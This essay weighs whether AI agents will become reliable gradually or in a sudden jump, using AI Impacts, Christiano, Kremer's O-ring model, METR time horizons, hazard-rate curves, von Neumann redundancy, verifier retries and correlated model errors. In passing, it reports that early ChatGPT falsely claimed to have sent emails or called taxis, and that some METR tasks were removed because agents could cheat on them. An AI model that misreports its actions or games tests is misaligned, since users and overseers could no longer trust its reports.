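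Some people see human evolution as a precedent for a rapid jump. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page, compares the scientific ability of chimpanzees and humans and suggests that some extra part made human intelligence much more general. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, isn't persuaded. It argues in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that evolution wasn't selecting for science, so we can't tell how suddenly it would have produced scientists if it had been. Humans may also owe their success more to language, which lets them share discoveries, than to individual intelligence.

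Applied to reliability, the argument has four premises:

- The job needs every part, and strength in one part can't make up for the absence of another.
- Reliability is the only part missing.
- An unreliable AI is of little use, since otherwise most of the benefit would come before the last part did.
- Reliability arrives quickly, and for most tasks together.

The case depends most on the claim that nothing besides reliability is missing. The investment firm Sequoia Capital published an interview with Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, under a title that makes almost exactly this claim, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*.

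If that is right, the first fully reliable system would also be far better than a person in other ways. AI Impacts illustrates this argument with a self-driving car. The car has to be good enough at everything before it can drive alone, and by then it may be much better than any human at noticing bicycles. Likewise, an agent that matched an accountant's reliability would already work many times faster and know far more tax law. AI Impacts responds that new technology usually doesn't have to replace a person all at once. People work alongside it first, and they start using its unusual strengths then.

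Some evidence suggests that a fix can spread quickly across tasks. Early versions of ChatGPT would generate false claims that they had sent an email or called a taxi, which they couldn't do. Schulman told Patel that about 30 training examples mostly fixed this, even for abilities the examples didn't mention. If other kinds of failure respond in the same way, reliability could improve by several nines at once.

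Reinforcement learning may also be unusually good at producing reliability. Patel mentioned research from Tsinghua University in which a model without this training could solve the same problems as a trained one if it had enough tries. The training had mainly made right answers more likely, raising the success rate of a single attempt towards pass@k. Someone who expects reliability soon would hope to see this result.

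But that result weakens the case for a rapid jump. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities dependable, it will produce reliable models that can do nothing new. Douglas doubted that the result would last. He thought the models studied had probably had little reinforcement learning compared with their original training, and he noted that the same method had taught systems to play Go better than the best humans.

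The way companies train models suggests that reliability comes one skill at a time. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In May 2025, Patel asked Douglas about tax returns, and Douglas said that one person could solve the problem in a month if someone at an AI company cared enough. At that rate each skill takes little work, but there are thousands of skills, and a developer who has to train them one by one won't get a sudden jump across the economy.

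### What the last step is worth

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after it in 1993. He supposed that a product takes n steps and that its expected value depends on the quality of every one:

value = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the quality of one step, between 0 and 1, and B is the value when every step goes perfectly. If nine steps are perfect and the tenth is worthless, the product is worthless too.

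Because the qualities multiply, an improvement in one step is worth more when the others are better. In a product with ten steps, raising the quality of one step by 0.1 adds about 0.02% of B if the other nine each have a quality of 0.5, but about 9% if they each have a quality of 0.99, more than 450 times as much. If agents are already good at everything except reliability, improving reliability should therefore matter far more than the earlier improvements did.

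Automating the last steps of a job raises output per worker much more than automating the first. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour. Automating the first step cuts the work from ten hours to nine, so each worker can do 11% more jobs. Automating the ninth cuts it from two hours to one, which doubles output per worker. If machines do a share p of the work, output per worker is 1/(1 − p) times what it was. Once machines do the tenth step as well, output no longer depends on the number of workers.

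In their working paper *O-Ring Automation*, University of Toronto economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb add to Kremer's model the idea that a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others and does them better. For example, a job might have two tasks, with the quality of the worker's output on each equal to the share of the day spent on it. Splitting the day evenly gives 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of the maximum value. If a machine does one task with a quality of 0.6, the worker can spend all day on the other, and the value rises to 0.6. If the machine does both, the value falls to 0.36.

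The company in this example would automate one task as soon as the machine's quality passed 0.25, but it wouldn't automate the other until the machine was nearly perfect or the wages saved made up for the lost quality. So the last task may be the most valuable to automate, but it also requires the most reliability, because the person doing it gives it their full attention. Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may need to automate several tasks together, in which case adoption happens in jumps even when the machines improve smoothly.

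Checking an AI agent's work is often the last task left for people. Suppose a company has 1,000 documents to process, and a person who costs $60 an hour needs an hour for each. An agent can process them all at negligible cost, and a person can then check each document in 15 minutes and redo each failure in an hour. Each failure that nobody catches costs the company $5,000.

| Agent's success rate | Human hours, checking everything | Cost, checking everything | Cost, checking nothing |
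|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | $18,000 | $250,000 |
| 99% | 260 | $15,600 | $50,000 |
| 99.9% | 251 | $15,060 | $5,000 |

Improving the agent from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of its failures but saves only 40 hours, because nearly all the work is checking. At 99.9%, the company is better off checking nothing and accepting one expensive failure, which saves the other 250 or so hours. Someone tracking only the hours would see almost no progress and then a sudden drop.

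The jump is in the amount of human checking, while the company's costs change much more smoothly. The best time to stop checking is at about 99.7%, where the two policies both cost around $15,000. Human work falls from 253 hours to none at that point, but the company's costs barely change. They fall by two-thirds afterwards, as the agent keeps improving.

The switching point also depends on what a failure costs. If an uncaught failure cost $100,000, the company would keep checking until the agent was about 99.98% reliable. Companies would stop checking different tasks at different times, which would spread the change over years unless reliability rose very quickly.

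### Would a slightly worse version come first?

The best-known argument against a jump comes from *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can do something important, someone will probably build one that does it slightly worse, and people will already be using it. The better version would therefore replace something nearly as good. AI Impacts published its own collection of arguments at about the same time, and its *Will AI see sudden progress?* refers readers to Christiano's account for a slightly different view.

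AI Impacts argues that copying software makes an existing jump bigger but can't create one. For example, a company that writes a better audio player can copy it to millions of computers overnight, but nothing dramatic happens because those computers already have a player that is only a little worse. The same should be true of AI agents, so being able to run a million copies of a reliable agent doesn't by itself imply a sudden change.

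Christiano also considered the claim that output leaps when machines take over the last of the work. The formula 1/(1 − p) treats the human share as work that machines can't do at all until they suddenly can. He thinks machines will first do it badly, then passably, then well, so that by the time people leave the process, they will be improving the output only modestly and it won't rise much when they go.

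How much of the benefit comes before an agent is reliable enough to work unchecked depends on how much faster it is to check the work than to do it. For the company with 1,000 documents, an agent that is 95% reliable already cuts the work from 1,000 hours to 300, so most of the saving comes while people are still checking. If checking a document took 45 minutes instead of 15, the same agent would save only 200 hours, and the company would save the other 800 only when it stopped checking.

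Programming has mostly fit Christiano's view. Developers used unreliable agents heavily as soon as those agents were worth supervising. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, but the company's staff still direct the work. Evidence from other fields is closer to the rapid jump that Aschenbrenner calls a sonic boom. If most professionals gain only modestly from AI, as Karpathy says, a more dependable agent could be much more useful to them.

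Earlier, slightly worse versions also soften a jump only if people have time to use them. Companies could adapt at every stage if agents took five years to go from 95% to 99.9% reliability, but if it took three months, most would still be writing their policies for the 95% agent. Even Christiano's gradual scenario is fast. In it, the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one, whereas at recent growth rates doubling takes more than 20.

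In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra suggested building an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell because it triple-checked everything. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", since he doesn't expect cost barriers to last long, but he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. If Christiano is right, such an agent should exist for some time before a cheap one does, which would give forecasters a warning.

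### How rare large jumps have been

AI Impacts also looked for jumps in the history of technology, measuring each by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. In 2007, for example, the best chess programs made slightly more than five years' worth of progress in one step.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 37 trends and finds ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* uses a looser count and lists 63 events that produced 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least 100 years.

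Jumps are less common than these numbers suggest, because the researchers mostly chose cases that seemed likely to contain one, and some of the trends run for centuries. AI Impacts concludes that the chance of a large jump in any particular technology is very low. It has seen no convincing argument for expecting AI to be different, though it considers the question open.

However, AI progresses so fast that a jump could be enormous without counting as large on this measure. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, or a more than 100,000-fold increase. A new model that raised the horizon from two hours to two working months overnight would equal only a little over four years of progress, too little to count among the 88.

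The count also leaves out measures that start at zero, such as the number of occupations that AI can do without help. AI Impacts defends this by arguing that if such a first step mattered, some broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too. That is a fair test of the missing-gear argument, and the document example would fail it because human hours collapsed but costs didn't.

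The historical record is therefore a reason to doubt that AI's underlying abilities will leap by decades' worth of progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether a year or two of ordinary progress might suddenly make agents reliable enough to work unsupervised.

### What else might be missing

Even people who expect a sudden jump disagree about which missing capability would trigger it. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that something may "click" once AI has long-term memory and can keep learning, but adds that there may be a dozen other candidates. This supports the idea of a jump but weakens the case that reliability is the last obstacle, because an AI that lacked both memory and reliability would still be stuck after gaining only one of them.

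Someone who is fairly confident that AI already has each of the other abilities it needs can easily be too confident that reliability is the only thing missing. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI's memory is already good enough, and the same chance for its judgment and its ability to learn on the job. If the three are independent, the chance that only reliability is missing is 0.8³, or about 51%. The true figure may be higher, since one advance could supply all three and they probably aren't independent.

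Learning on the job is the most frequently mentioned candidate. A new employee who is told about a mistake mostly stops making it. Patel argues that if AI were close to learning like that, companies would have little reason to train skills into models in advance. He is therefore somewhat pessimistic about the next few years and "explosively bullish" about the long term. Bricken replied in the 2025 interview that agents can already look up what they need and store facts in a memory system, which may serve much of the same purpose.

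Learning and reliability may also overlap. An agent that forgets every correction will keep repeating its errors, and customers will reasonably call it unreliable. If many failures are of this kind, developers won't reach the later nines of reliability until they solve learning, and solving it would bring both at once. That would produce the predicted jump, but only after a research breakthrough, and nobody could say when that would happen.

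Judgment is harder to train because it is harder to score. Douglas told Patel that he expects AI to help win a Nobel Prize before it writes a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work has more stages where someone can check the result. For the same reason, an agent might become very reliable at running experiments but remain poor at choosing them.

That combination might still be enough to transform AI research. In a 2026 interview with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Patel discussed whether AI needs the skills it can't be trained on. A company already has people with good judgment. If choosing experiments takes a tenth of their time and reliable agents do everything else, the same staff could direct up to ten times as many experiments, provided they had enough computing power to run them.

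Aschenbrenner goes further and expects millions of automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. AI Impacts is sceptical of such forecasts because feedback loops are common but very few run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. But a tenfold increase in experiments requires agents that can run experiments without anyone checking them, not a feedback loop. It could happen while people still made the important decisions and before AI reached the threshold.

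## How success falls with task length, and how long each gain in reliability takes

Long tasks demand more reliability than short ones because every step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose a task has n steps, an agent does each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the result. Then

P(success) = p^n.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy lets it take on projects ten times as long. LeCun, however, used the same formula to argue that language models can't produce long answers.

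### Why steady progress can look like a jump

Imagine a customer who wants to hand over a job with 500 steps, and an agent whose error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Errors per 1,000 steps | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.03% |
| 1 | 8 | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 13% |
| 3 | 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 1 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 88% |

The agent improves at the same pace throughout, but a customer who tried it in year 1 and again in year 4 would think that something dramatic had happened. After that, its success rate rises more slowly, and at this pace it wouldn't complete the job 99% of the time until well into year 9. Compounding can therefore explain why agents that usually work might arrive suddenly, but it isn't a reason to expect the same of reliability of 99% or higher.

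In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, the paper Bricken cited to Patel, that this effect can produce apparent leaps in test scores. They gave arithmetic problems to models of different sizes from the GPT-3 family. When they gave credit only for a completely correct answer, the ability seemed to appear abruptly in the larger models. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, over 92% of the abilities reported to appear suddenly did so under one of two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

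Later research found jumps that scoring can't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams, and scores began rising sharply at the same point whether the researchers counted correct answers or used the probability that the model gave to the correct one. A November review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some sharp transitions but not all of them. So a forecaster who sees a sudden rise in whole-task success should check whether the error rate per step also fell suddenly or only gradually.

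### When one error leads to another

Short tests can also make progress look slower than it is. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model's gains in accuracy can shrink while the length of task it can complete grows exponentially. If its accuracy per step rises from 92% to 96%, then to 98% and 99%, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success roughly doubles each time, from about 8 to 17, 34 and 69.

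They then tested whether models make errors at a constant rate. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than the model's error rate on the first turn.

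The models became less accurate as they went along, which could have been due to the growing length of the conversation or to their own earlier mistakes. To find out, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The models made more new errors when the record contained more wrong answers. Very large models stayed accurate over 100 turns when the record was correct, but got worse when it contained errors. The researchers suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

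Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one go. GPT-5 could add up lists of up to 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, those results would imply one error in about 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps, respectively. All three models would then score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, too close together to show much difference between them.

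This supports the view that reliability will come soon, because a new way of training models removed a type of failure that making them larger had not. But adding up numbers is much simpler than most jobs. It has only one right path, and the researchers counted any wrong total as a failure even if the model corrected itself later. They also read failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked similar, though they admit such judgments are subjective.

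### Ord's half-life

Most work doesn't divide into equal steps, so Ord, like METR, measured tasks in human time. He supposed that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, stays constant from start to finish. Success then decays with task length in the way that a radioactive element decays with time, and T50 is the half-life:

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t / T50).

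To find the horizon at any other success rate p, we set the left side equal to p and take logarithms:

T_p / T50 = ln p / ln 0.5.

This makes T80 about a third of T50, T90 a seventh, T99 1/69 and T99.9 1/693. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a full day's work would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. Under the model, it would have only a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row.

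Halving the hazard rate doubles the time horizon at every success rate. Kwa and colleagues' original results fit this well, with T50 doubling every 212 days and T80 every 213. However, both horizons come from the same fitted curve, and no one has a comparable trend for T99.

If T99 does follow the same trend, each additional nine of reliability takes about 23 months when horizons double every seven months, or about 13 months when they double every four. Going from 99% to 99.9% on tasks of a fixed length requires a tenfold cut in the hazard rate, which takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon, since 2^3.3 is about 10. Every later nine requires another 3.3 doublings.

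Both paces have some support. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its trend with more tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These figures depend on which tasks METR uses. With the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Switching to the new ones raised the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similarly fast recent progress on science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months.

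Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work therefore doesn't imply a long delay. An agent that is 90% reliable at a task today would reach 99.9% in a little over two years at the faster pace and in about four at the slower one. A steady pace also wouldn't show that Karpathy is right about effort, since rising investment could keep the pace steady even if Dolgov is right.

### A hazard rate that falls

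Ord noticed from the start that his model didn't fit people. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they should have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25% because it mistakenly halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it. He suggested that people might be better than AI models at recovering from earlier mistakes.

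In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It lets the hazard rate change as the task goes on:

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^((t / T50)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. The hazard rate rises over time when k is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter if k is 0.6 and by about a third if k is 0.37.

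This persuaded Ord, who wrote in February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He also noted that k had hardly changed as models improved. Developers had cut the hazard rate by about the same factor at every stage of a task, but agents had not moved closer to the human pattern, in which people who get past the early part of a task rarely fail later.

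For a given T50, a falling hazard rate means a shorter T99. A lower k means more of the failures happen early, so the agent fails more often on short tasks. Ord's original estimates of T99 were therefore probably too long.

It is also unclear whether any agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. METR records whether each run succeeded but not when it went wrong, so the falling hazard is inferred by comparing tasks of different lengths. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the agent's chance of failing in the next hour stayed constant on each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. About 27% of its runs fail in the first hour, but only 7% of those that survive four hours fail in the fifth, because most of the runs on hard tasks have already failed by then.

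In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks of a certain length and never solved another third, which suggests a lot of this mixing. If so, some of the gap between T50 and T99 is due to missing capability. Mixing also helps to reconcile Hamilton's result with the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which errors became more likely as the task went on. They studied one simple task and found the effect only in models that didn't reason, while METR's data cover many different tasks.

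### A projection for 99% success

METR's logistic curve, with slope β, gives

T_p = T50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Hamilton found that the logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead. To show how much the choice matters, we apply both to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its public results in May 2026. Its T80 was 3 hours 6 minutes. METR put its T50 at at least 16 hours and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the calculation below uses exactly 16 hours (960 minutes).

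Ord's original model uses only T50 and gives a T99 of 960 ÷ 69, or about 14 minutes. It also predicts a T80 of more than five hours, well above the measured value, which suggests that 14 minutes is too high.

The other two curves can pass through both measured points. For the logistic curve, T80 ÷ T50 equals (1/4)^(1/β), so β is about 0.84 and T99 is 960 × (1/99)^(1/0.84), or about 4 minutes. For the Weibull curve, T80 ÷ T50 equals 0.322^(1/k), so k is about 0.69 and T99 is 960 × 0.0145^(1/0.69), or about 2 minutes.

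If a company wants an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, T99 would have to grow 34-fold from 14 minutes, 115-fold from 4 minutes or 230-fold from 2 minutes. Assuming every horizon keeps growing at the same rate, that takes 5.1, 6.8 or 7.8 doublings respectively.

| Curve | T99 now | Months to 99% on 8-hour tasks, doubling every 4 / 7 months | Further months to 99.9%, doubling every 4 / 7 months |
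|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 14 minutes | 20 / 36 | 13 / 23 |
| Logistic | 4 minutes | 27 / 48 | 16 / 28 |
| Weibull | 2 minutes | 31 / 55 | 19 / 34 |

If we count from May 2026, an agent would reach 99% success on eight-hour tasks during 2028 at the faster pace of progress, and between spring 2029 and the end of 2030 at the slower one. The date depends somewhat more on the pace than on the choice of curve. Reaching 99.9% would take another one to three years.

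If AI has to do month-long projects with the same 99% success, the length of task it can handle must double another 4.4 times, from 8 hours to 167. That moves the range to between mid-2029 and mid-2033. The calculation can therefore support either years of delay or a fairly quick finish, depending on the threshold and pace a forecaster assumes.

These projections all apply to the kind of software and research tasks that METR uses. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If the horizon for some occupation is currently 100 times shorter, reaching the same horizon takes 6.6 more doublings, or more than two years even at the faster pace.

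### Why the data can't settle which curve is right

The projection extrapolates from success rates of 50% and 80% to 99%, and then forward by another five to eight doublings. METR's measurements cover only about eight doublings, over the roughly three years from the first GPT-4 to Mythos Preview.

Even the starting estimate of T99 is sensitive to the estimate of T50. If Mythos Preview's true T50 were 24 hours and its T80 stayed the same, its T99 would fall from 4 minutes to less than 2, because the logistic curve would have to be shallower to pass through both points. With a T50 of 12 hours, its T99 would rise to 8 minutes.

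A few unexpected failures on very easy tasks can distort the curve in a similar way. In March, METR (2026) tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's estimated T50 dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its T80 nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The real failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised T50 and lowered T80.

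Gaps in the data can have the opposite effect. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but had an estimated T50 of only 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours long, which pulled the whole curve down.

We would need many more results from short tasks to choose between the logistic and Weibull curves. The two curves pass through the same points at 50% and 80%, so they differ little in between. On tasks of about 4 minutes, the logistic curve predicts that Mythos Preview fails 1% of the time, and the Weibull predicts 1.6%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, we would need about 2,500 independent tasks. On 16-second tasks, where the predicted failure rates are 0.1% and 0.24%, we would need about 5,000. METR's set has about 230 tasks, ranging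 from one second to more than 20 hours.

The two curves often disagree more than in this example, because researchers usually fit each curve to all the data instead of making both pass through the same two points. Ord reports that the Weibull curve can put T99 at one-twentieth of what the logistic predicts, compared with half in the calculation for Mythos Preview. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds its account of failure more plausible, but he calls the horizons for 99% reliability "deeply uncertain".

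There is some reason to distrust the Weibull for very short tasks. If people have a T50 of an hour and a half and a k of 0.37, the formula implies that they fail 1% of the time on tasks lasting a twentieth of a second, which can't be a sensible description of human reliability. The curve may still describe longer tasks well, but we shouldn't assume that a simple formula that fits the middle of the data also fits the extremes.

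Repeating the same easy tasks is no substitute for testing agents on more of them if the agents fail on the same few inputs every time. Kim, Gu and colleagues generated many variations of school mathematics problems by changing the numbers. In one problem, certain values, such as those that required multiplying 35 by 43, accounted for about 82% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. There is no obvious reason why these values were harder.

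This pattern can make rare failures easier to study. Researchers would normally need around 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10%. By concentrating on inputs where failures were likely, Kim and colleagues cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. But varying the numbers in a mathematics problem is much easier than generating thousands of realistic variations on an office job.

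### What would break the calculation

The dates would be too late if progress sped up. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The 6.8 doublings that the logistic curve requires would then take 21 months instead of 27. An infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … adds up to 40. Every horizon would become infinite on that same date, so all the remaining nines would arrive together, as in the rapid jump scenario.

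METR's shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 are some evidence that progress is speeding up, but a single change of pace around 2024 would produce the same figures without any further acceleration. When Kwa and colleagues compared different trends on models released up to March 2025, a steady exponential fitted much better than a curve heading towards infinity. More recent models have been ahead of that exponential trend, but the newest measurements are also the least precise, so they don't help much in distinguishing a single change of pace from continuing acceleration.

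The dates would be too early if some errors did not become rarer as agents improved. Suppose an agent always fails one task in 200 for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading the instructions. To succeed 99% of the time overall, it can fail only about another 0.5% of tasks for other reasons. Under a constant hazard rate, that requires one extra doubling of its T50, which takes four to seven months. But it could not reach 99.9%, however long its T50 became. If it failed one task in 100 for reasons unrelated to length, it could not reach even 99%.

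METR tried a curve that caps the success rate at 99.5%, inspired by research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the ordinary logistic curve. So the current data are compatible both with a cap that would keep reliability from reaching 99.9% and with no cap.

A floor might not be permanent, though. The errors that Sinha and colleagues found didn't go away when models got larger, but they did when models used reasoning. Someone who had studied only models without reasoning could easily have mistaken them for a fixed limit. Retries and voting could also lower a floor, but only when the failures aren't the same every time.

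Faulty tests can make the failure rate seem to have a floor when it doesn't, because they cap even a perfect agent's score. When METR revised its tasks in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 and changed the definitions of another 40, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. Faults on that scale have a limited effect on an estimate of T50, but they make it impossible to tell a 99% reliable agent from a 99.99% reliable one.

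## Whether errors can be caught and corrected, and which thresholds need high reliability

An agent that makes mistakes can still be reliable if something catches them in time. Suppose each step of a 100-step task has a 1% chance of going wrong. Without correction, the agent completes the task 37% of the time. If it catches and repairs 90% of its errors, only one step in 1,000 is left with an uncorrected error, and the agent completes the task 90% of the time.

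That is a tenfold cut in the error rate, which would otherwise take one to two years on METR's trend. A developer who found a good enough checking method could perhaps add it to existing agents in weeks. Checking is therefore a plausible mechanism for a rapid jump, as long as developers can catch most errors cheaply.

The idea is much older than language models. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build a dependable machine from undependable parts. In a simple version, three copies of a component do each calculation and a fourth component passes on the majority's answer. The fourth can fail too. If x is the chance that each copy is wrong and e is the fourth component's failure rate, the chance of a wrong result is

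e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³).

Suppose the machine repeats this stage after stage. If e is 1%, the error rate settles at about 1%. If e is 10%, it settles at about 15%. But if e is above one in six, errors build up faster than voting removes them, and the output ends up no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann could make the whole machine as dependable as he liked by using many more copies, provided the failure rate was low enough.

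An agent that doesn't correct its errors succeeds less often as tasks get longer, whereas a machine that does can keep going almost indefinitely if its components fail at less than a critical rate. An agent whose failure rate fell below such a threshold might quite suddenly start completing long tasks that it used to fail. However, von Neumann assumed that components fail independently, and language models' errors often aren't independent.

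### Retrying until a check passes

An agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, but it needs a verifier to pick out the successful attempt.

Verifiers make mistakes, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the limit that these put on retrying. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, T the chance that the verifier accepts a right result, and F the chance that it accepts a wrong one. However many attempts the agent makes, the result that it finally accepts is right with probability

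pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

The table below applies this to a verifier that accepts every right result but lets some wrong ones through.

| Wrong results the verifier accepts | Final accuracy, agent right 30% of the time | Final accuracy, agent right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.99% |

The nines of reliability of an agent and its verifier roughly add up. If an agent is right 90% of the time (one nine) and a verifier stops 99% of its wrong results (two nines), only 0.1% of the agent's results are wrong and get through, which is three nines. Building this pair may be much easier than building an agent that is right 99.9% of the time on its own.

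The calculation is too optimistic if some wrong answers are unusually convincing. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 60% of the wrong answers each have a 75% chance of passing any one check. Checking every answer many times and taking the majority verdict lets nearly all of these through, so final accuracy falls from 56% with a single check to 50%.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a related problem in programming. Models retried coding tasks until their programs passed human-written tests, and the researchers counted a penalty for programs that passed but had hidden bugs. The benefit of retrying soon levelled off and then turned negative, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and programs that passed on the remaining hard tasks were more likely to be wrong. Today's models are much stronger, but they will still have this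 problem with tasks at the edge of their ability.

### Voting and shared errors

Without a verifier, a developer can run several models, or one model several times, and take the most common answer. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a majority of three answers will be wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority of five will be wrong 0.9% of the time.

Now suppose that all the voters fail together on 4% of tasks and make their other errors independently. Each voter is still wrong 10% of the time, but a majority vote is wrong on 5.1% of tasks with three voters, 4.2% with five, and 4% with a thousand.

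When models vote on answers, some errors can remain however many models vote, even if there are no tasks that every model gets wrong. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, for a simple mathematical model of voting, that this happens whenever errors are positively correlated. By its formula, if models are 90% accurate and their underlying tendencies to err have a correlation of 0.5, a vote among an unlimited number of them would still get 3.5% of questions wrong.

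When the same model answers a question many times and the most common answer is chosen by vote, adding votes makes accuracy converge to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) took 10,000 samples per problem and found that many mathematics problems had correct solutions that turned up only occasionally. A vote would reject those solutions even though a verifier could find them.

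The most capable models make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3%, barely better than the average judge. By the researchers' measure, the three judges supplied about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled the independent evidence, but the larger panel was still less accurate than the three strongest judges alone.

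This problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

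People's errors seem to overlap less than AI models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That weakens the suggestion by a reader of *AI's Reliability Gap* that different models could review one another's work as a software team does. The models could still catch many mistakes, but probably fewer than a team of people with the same individual accuracy.

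A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the right answer was nearly always available, but the vote didn't always select it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

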